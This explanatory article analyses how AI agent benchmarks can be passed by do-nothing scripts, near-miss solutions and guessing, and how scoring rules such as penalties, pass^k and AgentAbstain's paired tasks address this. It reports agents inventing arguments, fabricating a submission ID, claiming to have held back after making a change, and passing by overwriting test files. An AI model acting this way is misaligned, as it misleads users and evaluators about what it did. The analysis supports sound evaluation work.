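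The percentage is also inflated because most of the episodes were successful. The experts passed 365 of the 420, so an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them 87 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is about 0.83, which is still high. The absence of false passes is less informative, since only the 55 failed episodes could have produced one.

The results provide almost no evidence about the judge. The program's checks alone passed 348 episodes, and adding the judge reduced that to 346. The 95.5 percent figure is therefore evidence that state checks work well on tasks with a clear final state, where a judge is least necessary.

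State checks would not have caught the agent that created a report without finding the information for it, because the file existed. Most MCP-Atlas questions leave no change in state to check, so the verdict would still depend on the judge. For such tasks, Mo and colleagues suggest that the judge look for evidence supporting each key point separately in the raw tool outputs. The judge would then compare a news report with the articles the agent retrieved, so the designers wouldn't need to know the day's news in advance.

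## What an agent without the skill would score

Checking verdicts by reading episodes is slow; the three experts who audited 496 episodes needed 89 hours. A faster test is to run a scripted agent that obviously lacks the skill and see what it scores. A script that never reads a booking can't apply an airline's refund policy, so if it passes a refund task, passing that task is weak evidence that an agent can apply the policy.

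Few benchmarks publish the score an agent without the skill would get. Zhu and colleagues call for one in their checklist, but of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, had reported anything similar (the results of a search engine).

### Five scripted agents

| Script | What it does | What its passes expose |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Makes no calls and sends no messages | The evaluator accepts the starting state or an empty answer |
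| Always decline | Answers every request with "I can't help with that" | Refusals earn credit without any evidence behind them |
| Always call | Calls the first tool listed, with values copied from the request | The task needs no choice of tool, or no decision about whether to use one |
| List everything | Puts all the data it can get into its answer | The text check looks for the right answer and ignores wrong ones |
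| Near-miss | Replays the reference solution with one step missing or one argument changed | The evaluator doesn't check every requirement |

The first four scripts use no information about the task. The near-miss script starts from the answer key, so its passes show how large a mistake the evaluator accepts.

Different scripts can be nearly opposite in what they pass. BFCL V3 has 1,122 irrelevance items, which a model passes by making no call. The do-nothing and always-decline scripts would pass all of them, about a quarter of the benchmark's 4,441 items, while the always-call script would fail them all. (The official score weights the categories, so this isn't a leaderboard score.)

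Random behaviour is another useful baseline. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents take part in behavioural experiments, includes a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. The developers ran the script ten times per task and graded it with the same code they used for the agents. Their first run showed that random responses passed four measures too easily, so they tightened two, replaced one and dropped one. The script still gets full credit for completion because it always reaches the end of the experiment.

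### Doing nothing at the airline desk

Zhu and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent, a script that never answered the customer, on τ-bench. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38 percent) and 6 percent of the retail tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, had passed about 35 percent of the airline tasks in the benchmark's own paper. The do-nothing agent also outscored OpenAI's o3-mini, as Kang (2025) notes in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*.

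The script passes tasks in which the policy forbids what the customer wants, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The reference solutions for these tasks change nothing, so the untouched database matches the expected one. The tasks also have no required strings, so the script gets the full reward.

The script looks even better on pass^*k*, which counts only tasks that an agent passes on all *k* attempts. The script does the same thing every time, so it scores 38 percent for any *k*, while a real agent's score usually falls as *k* rises.

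A second script replied with all the data in the database. It made no changes either, so it passed the same 19 airline tasks. It also passed tasks that leave the database unchanged but require a particular string, because the string appeared somewhere in its reply. Some of these strings are as short as "4". This added one airline task (2 percent) and 3.6 percent of the retail tasks, for totals of 40 and 9.6 percent. An ordinary agent would need many separate lookups to collect the data, so the 38 percent of airline tasks that a script can pass just by making no changes is the more serious problem.

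*LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of web tasks, partly prevents agents from passing by listing every candidate answer. An answer passes only if it contains an expected value and none of the alternatives the designers excluded. The rule works only if the designers anticipated the wrong answers, and it could also fail a correct answer that mentions an excluded value only to reject it.

### Empty replies elsewhere

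*WebArena* (2023) follows earlier question-answering tests in including requests that can't be fulfilled, for example because the website lacks the function or the user lacks permission. The expected answer to these tasks is "N/A", and a language model judges whether the agent's reply means the same thing. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted an empty reply, so an agent that does nothing could pass about 36 of the 812 tasks (4.4 percent). The judge also made mistakes on ordinary answers. It accepted a reply that gave 45 minutes for a walk and 8 for a drive, a total of 53, when the journey took 63.

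The researchers later released a patch for τ-bench that, according to the code page for UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, stops a do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38 percent. The page lists no corresponding fix for WebArena. The closest is *WebArena Verified*, a separate revision whose developers audited all 812 tasks, replaced substring matching with stricter comparisons, and required replies in a structured format with an explicit status code. An agent that can't complete a task now has to report that, so giving no answer should no longer pass. *LoWAgent* similarly requires the agent to return "N/A" itself.

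These changes stop the do-nothing script, but the always-decline script would still pass all the impossible tasks by returning "N/A" for every task.

Real agents can benefit from the same kind of fault without trying to. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a WildClawBench episode in which an agent that had to summarise a chapter read the file and stopped without writing anything. The harness's validity check marked the submission invalid, but the scoring code still gave it a perfect score.

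### When a script matches the best models

A script can also score well when the harness handles most of the task. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where agents collect trade records from a simulated service that returns errors, duplicates and misleading summary rows. Two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, scored 97.5 out of 100, and a rule-based script with no language model scored 96.8.

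The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the results, which left the model little to decide. The scorer was also weak, because it graded the form of the submission and the agent's own account of its work but didn't compare the records with the correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave 0.987 to both a correct set of records and a set with invented identifiers, and 0.648 to an empty data file with a tidy log.

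The researchers then made the models responsible for these steps and graded the records directly. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now scored between 0 and 0.974. Both changes were needed, because the better scorer still graded the harness's work when used with the old harness, and the old scorer barely penalized the models' real mistakes.

They also recommend testing fixed policies before running any models. For example, one script could always retry a failed request and another could always skip it. If both earn the same score, the benchmark can't measure whether a model chooses well between them. Models may also all make the same choice. In a version where retrying or skipping was the only important decision left to the model, no model skipped a request in 120 episodes, so the test couldn't show the effect of that choice.

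### Near-misses in τ²-bench

Doing nothing is an easy error to catch. In their work on Veritas, Zhang and colleagues tested whether τ²-bench's evaluator also detects small errors. They used 146 airline and banking tasks, each with a reference solution recorded as a list of calls. A program turned each list into several candidates (episodes with a known correct verdict) and ran each one in a fresh environment.

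| Candidate | How the program builds it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Makes the recorded calls | Pass |
| No-op | Makes no calls | Fail |
| Near-miss | Removes one step, or moves one argument to a neighbouring value | Fail |
| Equivalent | Adds something harmless, such as an extra lookup | Pass |

Suppose the reference solution cancels a reservation and books another flight with one checked bag. One near-miss would leave out the cancellation, and another would book two bags. The results fell into three groups:

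| Result | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator judges every candidate correctly | 89 | 61% |
| It fails the no-op but passes at least one near-miss | 33 | 23% |
| The reference solution doesn't change the database | 24 | 16% |

In the second group, the evaluator caught an average of 53 percent of a task's near-misses, so an agent that made one such mistake per task would pass about half the time.

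The 24 tasks in the last group all come from the airline domain. Doing nothing leaves the database in the correct state, and these tasks don't check which calls the agent made. One task also requires certain information in the agent's messages, so an agent that does nothing fails it but gets full marks on the other 23. τ²-bench has 50 airline tasks, so such an agent could score about 46 percent on them, more than on the original benchmark. However, Zhang and colleagues gave the evaluator an empty episode, and a live run might end differently if the harness treats silence as an error.

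The evaluator accepted every equivalent candidate, but these candidates only added harmless steps to the reference solution, so the result doesn't show whether the evaluator would reject a different but equally good solution, such as another flight that suits the customer.

Near-misses also need human review, since a solution with a part missing can still be correct. Zhang and colleagues removed single lines from the reference solutions of DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and 50 of the altered solutions still got full marks. In at least 18 of these, the missing line was only a comment or documentation. They therefore counted only larger deletions, which still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the official tests accepted 44 altered solutions, but 34 of those met every requirement.

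To give trustworthy verdicts, an evaluator must judge all the candidates correctly, but that is not enough. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the result covers only the candidates they built, and agents can make other mistakes. A do-nothing score of zero is even weaker evidence. On 33 of the τ²-bench tasks, the evaluator fails an agent that does nothing but still accepts near-misses. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless treat a do-nothing score of zero as confirmation that an evaluation is rigorous in their model example of good reporting. An agent could also score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the test files, and none of the five scripts would have revealed that.

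### When an unchanged database is the right outcome

One defense of τ-bench is that the do-nothing agent got those airline tasks right. The policy forbids the refund, so the database should stay as it was. The tasks are meant to test whether an agent gives in to the customer, and an agent that does so changes the database and fails.

Real agents seem to fail tasks that they could pass by doing nothing. *TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton leaderboard, lists 26 results between 10 and 56 percent, and half of them are below 38 percent. The lowest, from DeepSeek R1, is equivalent to passing five of 50 tasks. If Princeton used the same version of the tasks, R1 failed at least 14 of the 19 that doing nothing passes, most likely by making changes it shouldn't have made. An airline would want to know whether an agent does this, so removing these tasks would make the benchmark worse.

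But the defence shows only that a correct refusal must leave the database unchanged. The agent must also give the customer an answer and have grounds for it. The table shows four ways to handle the non-refundable ticket.

| What the agent does | Database unchanged | States a refusal | Looked up the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Says it has issued the refund, but makes no call | Yes | No | No |
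| Declines at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads the booking, then declines and explains why | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An evaluator that checks only the database passes all four agents. If it also required a stated refusal, it would fail the first two, including the one that lied to the customer. It would fail the third, which happened to be right about this ticket, only if it also required a lookup.

A program can check for the lookup by searching the record for a call that returned the booking before the agent declined. It should accept any function that returns the necessary data, or it will fail agents that found the same facts another way. This check is a small example of measuring the process as well as the outcome, which Zhu and colleagues recommend on the checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

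The refusal is harder to check because agents can word it in many ways. A status code or a dedicated function for declining would let a program detect it, as the call to `transfer_to_human_agents` does in τ²-bench's telecom tasks. A model could judge the refusal instead, but none of the τ²-bench tasks Zhang and colleagues examined counts a model's judgment towards the verdict.

Even the full set of checks can't detect an agent that reads every booking and then always refuses the refund, unless the benchmark also includes a task in which the customer is entitled to one.

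### Subtracting the baseline

If a script without the skill passes some of the tasks, it is tempting to subtract its score from everyone else's. The usual correction for a score *s* and a baseline *b* is:

> corrected score = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

The formula holds if an agent's skill lets it pass a share *c* of the tasks and it passes the rest at the baseline rate *b*. Its score is then *s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*b*, and solving for *c* gives the formula. With the do-nothing baseline of 0.38, the best result on Princeton's leaderboard falls from 56 percent to (0.56 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or 29 percent, and GPT-4o's falls from 35 percent to about −5 percent.

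The correction makes sense for a multiple-choice test, where a guesser has the same chance on every question. In τ-bench, the do-nothing agent always passes the same 19 airline tasks and never passes the other 31. Real agents can pass those 19 for good reasons, and the formula ignores this. Consider two hypothetical agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes among the 19 tasks that doing nothing passes | 19 | 9 |
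| Passes among the other 31 tasks | 9 | 19 |
| Score | 56% | 56% |
| Corrected score | 29% | 29% |

Agent A's corrected score is its success rate on the 31 tasks where doing nothing fails, which is 9 out of 31, or 29 percent. If it read the booking and the policy each time and explained its refusal, it also earned its passes on the other 19 tasks, but the formula gives it no credit for them. Agent B completed 61 percent of the 31 tasks but failed ten of the other 19 by making changes it shouldn't have made. Its corrected score is also 29 percent, less than half its success rate on the 31 tasks.

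A negative corrected score can mislead in the same way. GPT-4o scored below the do-nothing agent, even though it could complete tasks that require changing the database, which the do-nothing agent never can.

A better report would state the baseline and score the two groups of tasks separately. Agent A would score 100 and 29 percent, and agent B would score 47 and 61 percent. Readers would still need to know whether A got its perfect score by reading bookings or by doing nothing. To establish that, the evaluator would have to check for both a lookup and a refusal.

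### An agent that had seen the test

A scripted baseline can't show whether an agent had access to the answers beforehand. On 8 December 2025, Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard. It was a few-shot agent, meaning its prompt included worked examples of the job, and the file of examples turned out to contain tasks from the test itself.

An agent without the skill can pass a task by copying the calls from an example. The pass may be correct, because the agent has made the right change to the database. A script that replayed every reference solution would also pass any sound benchmark. Researchers can detect this kind of leak by comparing the agent's prompt and examples with the test tasks, or by testing the agent on new, unpublished tasks.

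## Whether the score rewards guessing

A capable agent can also pass tasks by guessing. When it is unsure what to do, it can guess or hold back, and the scoring rule determines which choice earns more.

### The expected score of a guess

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel "my flight to Denver" and has two bookings to Denver. If the agent picks one at random, its chance *p* of cancelling the right one is 50 percent. Most benchmarks give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and an agent that declines also gets 0 because the flight is still booked. The expected scores are therefore:

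> guessing: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*
>
> abstaining: 0

When a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average if the guess has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. In its example, a model that always guesses when unsure scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, including SWE-bench, score wrong answers and abstentions the same.

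How much guessing helps depends on the kind of answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that guessing on a multiple-choice question helps even if the model has no information about the answer, whereas an open question requires some. Tool calls include both kinds. A blind guess at an argument with four allowed values is right a quarter of the time, but one at a booking number is almost certainly wrong.

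If a wrong action costs *c* points and abstaining still earns 0, the expected score of acting is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*). This is above zero only when

> *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

| Cost of a wrong action | Act only if the chance of success exceeds | Expected score of acting with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.0 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The SAT, an American university admissions test, deducted 0.25 points for each wrong answer until 2016. With five options per question, a random guess gained nothing on average. But *Paper close reading*, a 2026 forum post on the argument by Kalai and colleagues, notes that a student who could rule out one option still gained by guessing.

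Kalai and colleagues first choose the confidence *t* that a model should have before it answers, then set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*). They propose stating both numbers in the instructions for each question, so that the model can take the penalty into account.

Many tool-use benchmarks also include tasks where declining is correct and earns 1. If mistakes carry no penalty, an agent should make a call when its estimate of the probability that its best call is right, *p*, is greater than its estimate of the probability that no function fits, *q*. For example, if *p* is 40 percent and *q* is 30 percent, calling earns more on average than declining, even though the call is more likely to be wrong than right. Including these tasks therefore makes guessing less rewarding, but an agent can still raise its expected score by guessing when it isn't confident.

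### Whether the incentive explains the behaviour

Models may guess for reasons other than what the score rewards. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that changing the incentives can't remove hallucinations. In their view, a language model continues patterns in text and has no internal representation of what it knows, so it can't tell when to abstain even if abstaining earns points. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a store of facts and blocks the answer if the check fails.

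Training experiments count against the strong version of this claim. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The model had rarely abstained before training. Afterwards it abstained on 55 percent of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and 27.5 percent in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Its accuracy fell by less than 15 percent in relative terms, so it was not abstaining at random. For a benchmark, it is enough that abstention responds to the reward, though this doesn't show that the model understands its own ignorance.

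The forum post raises a different problem. If developers train models to maximise benchmark scores, and the scores reward guessing, it is unclear why leading models hallucinate less as their scores rise. Its author gave several models a prompt from the paper that requested Kalai's birthday, but only if they knew it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both said they didn't know. DeepSeek's model invented a date three times, but said it didn't know once the prompt explicitly offered that option. Binary scoring evidently doesn't force a model to guess, and a sentence in the prompt can influence guessing more than leaderboard incentives do.

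Scoring affects a model more directly when developers also use the benchmark for training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* uses this to explain Yin's finding that reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, is linked to tool hallucination. The training reward was zero for any response without the correct number, so the model was never rewarded for declining to answer.

An agent using tools often doesn't need to assess its own knowledge. If `cancel_reservation` requires a booking number and neither the request nor any lookup supplies one, the agent can find the gap by comparing the schema with the text it has. Ackermann and Emanuilov's objection is stronger when the call has all its arguments and the agent has to judge whether one of them is true.

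### Guesses that change something

A wrong answer to a factual question misleads the reader, while a wrong tool call can also spend money or delete data. An agent can guess at an argument, which function to call, or whether it has permission to act.

| Guess | Example | How it might pass | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented argument | Buys a stock the user hasn't named | The ticker matches the answer key | The user owns the wrong stock |
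| Unsuitable function | Sends an email because it has no function for Slack messages | A judge accepts "I've sent your message" | The colleague never sees it |
| Unauthorised write | Cancels a ticket without checking the policy | The ticket happens to be refundable | The customer loses the fare |

Unlike a model answering the birthday question, an agent can also look something up or ask the user. In τ-bench, the simulated customer replies to questions. If asking which Denver flight the customer means raises the chance of success from 50 to 95 percent, asking gives a higher expected score than guessing, even though the benchmark has no penalty for mistakes. The agent can also look up both bookings first without lowering its score, because the evaluator ignores extra reads.

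In BFCL's scripted dialogues, by contrast, an agent that asks a question gets no answer and can fail the dialogue, while guessing gives it some chance of passing. Binary scoring therefore discourages questions only when the harness doesn't answer them. Adding a simulated user who can reply may discourage guessing more than adding a penalty.

### Noisy-ToolBench

In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested how agents handle flawed requests. They first had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 real online tools, then sorted the flawed ones by defect. In 56 percent of these, the user had left out necessary information, such as the time for an alarm. Another 17 percent contained wrong information, 15 percent asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11 percent were ambiguous.

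They then built a benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, by introducing these defects into 200 clear requests from ToolBench. Each item comes with the question the agent should ask and the user's answer. If the agent's question is similar enough to the expected one, the harness gives that answer. Otherwise it replies that it can't provide more information.

When a request left out an argument, many agents invented it instead of asking for it. The table covers such requests and shows the effect of adding a prompt that told the agent to check the request and ask about anything missing.

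| Model | Asked the right question | With the added prompt | Made the correct calls | With the added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 94% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 90% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 54% | 26% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 80% | 22% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 78% | 16% | 54% |

Without the added prompt, o3-mini never asked the right question but still made the correct calls for 16 percent of requests. A benchmark that graded only the calls would count these as passes. Wang and colleagues credit the model's reasoning ability, which makes sense if the requests contained clues to the missing values. If they didn't, the model was lucky or the grading was wrong. GPT-4o judged the calls, and grading errors could account for some of the 16 percent. The automatic evaluation as a whole agreed with human annotators on 90 percent of 50 sampled cases.

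Asking questions helped because the harness answered them. With the added prompt, o3-mini made the correct calls more than three times as often, on a measure that gave no credit for asking. When the tools couldn't fulfil a request, the prompt also raised GPT-4o's rate of reporting this from 10 to 92 percent.

The benchmark also counts unnecessary questions, so an agent can't look good by asking about everything. On the requests with missing information, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.16 unnecessary questions per request and o3-mini averaged 0.42. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 5.34 in a framework that explores several lines of action, which would probably have made most users give up on it.

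All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Measured abstention rates for newer models also vary widely.

### What BFCL charges for never abstaining

A benchmark can discourage guessing without an explicit penalty if it includes enough tasks in which acting is wrong. The weight of those tasks then sets the price of never abstaining. According to EvalScope, BFCL V4's overall score is:

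> 40% agentic + 30% multi-turn + 10% live + 10% non-live + 10% hallucination

The agentic part consists of web search and memory tasks. The live and non-live parts contain single-turn requests; users contributed the live ones, and the benchmark's developers wrote the non-live ones. The hallucination part contains the irrelevance items, which a model passes by making no call. Applying this formula to the category scores in EvalScope's sample run gives the run's overall score.

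The table gives the highest possible scores for a model that always makes a call or gives an answer and for one that always declines.

| Part | Always acts | Always declines |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40 | 0 |
| Multi-turn | 30 | 0 |
| Live | 10 | 0 |
| Non-live | 10 | 0 |
| Hallucination | 0 | 10 |
| Overall | 90 | 10 |

An agent that never abstains therefore loses at most 10 points in the hallucination part. If every item counted equally, it would lose up to 22, because 1,124 of the 5,106 items that EvalScope lists are irrelevance items. The category weights more than halve this loss, and they also lower the score of an agent that declines everything from 22 points to 10.

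In EvalScope's sample run, with ten items per category, the model qwen-plus scored 95 percent on hallucination and 52.1 percent overall. If it had called a function on every irrelevance item, its overall score would have dropped by 9.5 points. To make up for this, it would have needed a weighted average of 10.6 more points in the other four parts. Few models decline so many solvable tasks that they would gain that much by always acting. But a model could still raise its score by guessing selectively, for instance in the agentic part, where a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0.

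The multi-turn part also includes dialogues in which the model has to wait for a missing function or value. These make up half of that part, or 15 points of the overall score. The scorer skips the turn in which the model should have waited, so a model that guesses instead loses points only if the guess leaves the simulated services in the wrong state or disrupts a later turn.

Live relevance, the category in which the model should make a call, doesn't count towards the overall score. Without it, a model can get a perfect hallucination score by never calling anything. The omission does little harm to the overall score, since such a model fails everywhere else and the category has only 16 items. But the hallucination score by itself doesn't test whether a model is too cautious.

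### Repeated attempts

Running each task several times can help distinguish skill from luck, depending on how the benchmark combines the attempts. Two common measures are pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k*, the chance that all of them do.

Suppose an agent has a 60 percent chance of success on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent.

| Attempts | pass@*k* | pass^*k* |
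|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% |
| 4 | 97% | 13% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 1.7% |

Pass@*k* rewards guessing. An agent that picks one of four functions at random has a 90 percent chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. Yao and colleagues explain that the measure suits tasks such as programming, where tests can identify the attempt that worked. An airline can't let an agent cancel a different booking on each of eight attempts and then keep the best result. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^*k* for customer service, where an agent has to be reliable.

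In practice, researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *m*, and estimate both measures from those runs:

> pass^*k* = average over tasks of C(*m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
>
> pass@*k* = 1 − average over tasks of C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is again the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The first fraction is the share of groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeds. With six successes in ten runs, pass^2 is 15/45, or 33 percent, and pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 87 percent. Squaring the observed success rate of 60 percent, which gives 36 percent here, overestimates the true pass^2 on average.

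The average does not show how successes are spread across tasks. If every retail task in τ-bench had given GPT-4o the same 61 percent chance of passing, its pass^8 would have been about 2 percent instead of about 25 percent, so the agent must have passed some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

A low pass^*k* can expose an agent that chooses at random, but not one that makes the same unfounded choice every time. Suppose two agents face 100 tasks like the one about the Denver flight, and neither asks which booking the customer means. One picks at random, and the other always cancels the earlier flight, which is the right one in half the tasks.

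| | Picks at random | Always picks the earlier flight |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 50% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 50% |
| pass^8 | 0.4% | 50% |

The second agent has no better grounds for its choice, but it passes the same 50 tasks on every run, so repeating the tasks can't reveal the habit. A designer could reveal it by changing only which flight the customer wants.

Pass^*k* can also penalise an agent for variation it didn't cause. The simulated customer words its messages differently on each run, and a judge model may give the same answer different grades. If each run of a faultless agent had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrongly marked as a failure, the agent's pass^8 would be 66 percent.

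### The case against penalties

Penalties would make scores reflect the harm that guesses do, but the size of the penalty can decide which agent wins. Consider three hypothetical agents that attempt 100 tasks, all of them solvable:

| | Bold agent | Cautious agent | Agent that always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 48 | 0 |
| Wrong | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Abstained | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Score if a mistake costs 0 | 80 | 48 | 0 |
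| Score if a mistake costs 1 | 60 | 46 | 0 |
| Score if a mistake costs 4 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Score if a mistake costs 9 | −100 | 30 | 0 |

The cautious agent outscores the bold one once the penalty for a mistake exceeds about 1.8 points. With a penalty of 9 points, the bold agent completes 80 tasks but scores lower than an agent that never helps anyone. This result would make sense for an agent that makes irreversible payments, but not for one that drafts emails for the user to check.

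Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which depends on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that even a somewhat arbitrary penalty is fair if the instructions state it, because a good model can adjust. Without a stated threshold, each model balances answering more questions against making fewer mistakes in its own way, and no model will be best for every purpose unless it is always right.

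*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deliberately omits the threshold and does not tell the systems that each wrong answer loses 4 points, in order to measure how readily each product abstains as customers receive it. This test suits a company that plans to use an agent with its default settings, but a company that writes its own instructions would learn more from a test that states the penalty.

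A single penalty is also too crude for most tool use. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is. Booking an aisle seat instead of a window seat would carry the same penalty, *c*, as cancelling the wrong family's holiday. A designer could set a separate penalty for each kind of wrong action, but would have to justify each one.

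Giving credit for abstention can instead reward a model for never answering. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, so a model that always abstained would get the maximum. Qwen3-8B didn't end up doing this, which the paper attributes to the training changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. That doesn't protect a benchmark that uses the same rule, because a script that declined every request would score 100 percent.

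Finally, penalties magnify the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose an agent completes every task correctly, but the evaluator wrongly fails 5 percent of its episodes. Under binary scoring, the agent averages 0.95 out of 1. If each recorded failure also subtracts 9 points, its average falls to 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5. Error rates of that size are common in audited tool-use benchmarks, so a designer who wants to add a heavy penalty needs to fix the evaluator first.

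## Scoring action and abstention together

Every blind strategy passed one of the two airline-ticket tasks, refundable or non-refundable, and failed the other. A designer can therefore avoid rewarding blind guesses by giving credit only to agents that handle both tasks correctly.

A score for acting or abstaining can mislead on its own. In tests described in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote correct function calls about equally often (54.5 and 55.5 percent). But when no function fitted the request, Llama abstained 79 percent of the time and Mistral only 46 percent. Another model, which scored 10.5 percent for correct calls, scored 97.5 percent for abstention because the parser couldn't read the format of its tool calls.

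AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, scores action and abstention together by giving every task in two versions that differ in a single detail.

### One task in two versions

In one pair, the user asks the agent to find the boarding-pass email for booking STN-48291 and save the attached ticket. The second version leaves out the booking code. The inbox contains several plausible emails, so the agent should ask which booking the user means. Nothing else differs, so the missing code is the likely reason for any change in the agent's behavior.

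Of the 263 pairs, 132 change the request in this way, 63 change the data, and 68 remove a tool or make it fail. The pairs cover the eight abstention scenarios about equally and run in 42 simulated environments. The two versions of the request average 308 and 310 characters, so an agent can't use length as a clue.

An agent that always acts can pass the first version of every pair but never the second, and an agent that always refuses does the opposite. Both score 0 percent on pairs. Now suppose an agent ignores the difference between the versions and acts with probability *q* on each. Its chance of acting on the first and abstaining on the second is

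> *q*(1 − *q*)

which is largest at *q* = ½, where it equals 25 percent. Changing *q* from pair to pair doesn't help, because no pair can contribute more than that. The limit does depend on the two runs being independent. An agent that remembered its first decision and always made the opposite one the second time would be right on half the pairs, so the harness has to start each run afresh.

### Four scores from five pairs

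The table shows invented results for one agent.

| Task | Change in the second version | Carries out the first | Declines the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a boarding pass | No booking code | Pass | Pass |
| Request relief supplies | No tool to verify the stock | Pass | Pass |
| Find a nonstop flight | The flight must also have a stop | Pass | Fail |
| Report where the user was | Location records disagree | Pass | Fail |
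| Copy a file to an archive | The user also wants the whole folder deleted | Fail | Pass |

AgentAbstain reports four scores, which would be as follows for this agent:

- Act accuracy is the share of first versions it passed: 4 of 5, or 80 percent.
- Abstain accuracy is the share of second versions it passed: 3 of 5, or 60 percent.
- Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which it passed both: 2 of 5, or 40 percent.
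- The conditioned abstention rate counts only the pairs whose first version it passed, and gives the share in which it also declined the second: 2 of 4, or 50 percent.

The first two scores don't determine the third. If they are 80 and 60 percent, paired accuracy could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, and it would be about 48 percent (0.8 × 0.6) if the two results were unrelated. The conditioned rate excludes tasks the agent couldn't do, but it means little by itself, because an agent that refused almost everything could carry out one task, decline its partner, and score 100 percent.

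### Checking the calls and the message

In 131 of the pairs, the user asks for an action that changes something, such as sending an email. A program searches the record for the state-changing calls that would carry out the request. The agent must make all of them in the first version and none in the second. A judge model, GPT-5.4, then reads only the agent's final message and decides whether the agent abstained. The agent must pass both checks. In the other 132 pairs, the user only wants information, and the judge's decision is the only check.

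Partial refusals count as abstention, so an agent that copies the file but declines to delete the folder is scored as abstaining. The program checks tool names but not their arguments. Act accuracy therefore measures whether the agent went ahead, not whether it did the job well, and an agent that saved the wrong ticket could still pass.

The two checks sort the runs on second versions into four outcomes:

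| Outcome | What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful abstention | Held back, and declined or asked a question | 59.9% |
| Implicit abstention | Didn't make the change, but didn't decline or ask either | 17.8% |
| No abstention | Made the change or delivered the report without objecting | 19.7% |
| Post-hoc abstention | Made the change, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

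Post-hoc abstention is rare, but when it happens the agent does the damage and misinforms the user. In a related failure, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 abstained post hoc in about 10 and 9 percent of their runs on tasks of this kind, where they should have left the data unchanged. The evaluator failed 98 of the 115 post-hoc cases. The other 17 passed because they were in informational tasks, where the program's check doesn't count. Some of those tasks include a tempting state-changing tool, so counting the check there too would catch these failures.

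Implicit abstention can include fabrication. In one task, Gemini 3 Flash had to verify the stock of relief supplies and then request some, but had no verification tool. It made no calls, invented the quantities, and reported a submission ID that didn't exist. This is implicit abstention by the definitions above. Liu, Zhang and colleagues count such runs as failures. Counting them as passes would raise the paired accuracy of Kimi K2.5, the model with the most such runs, by 24 points.

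Checking the calls also exposes attempts that don't change the final state. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 from an account that held $4,825.33. The simulated bank refused for lack of funds, so comparing balances would not have revealed the attempts. AgentAbstain's program fails these models because they made the call.

### Results for 17 models

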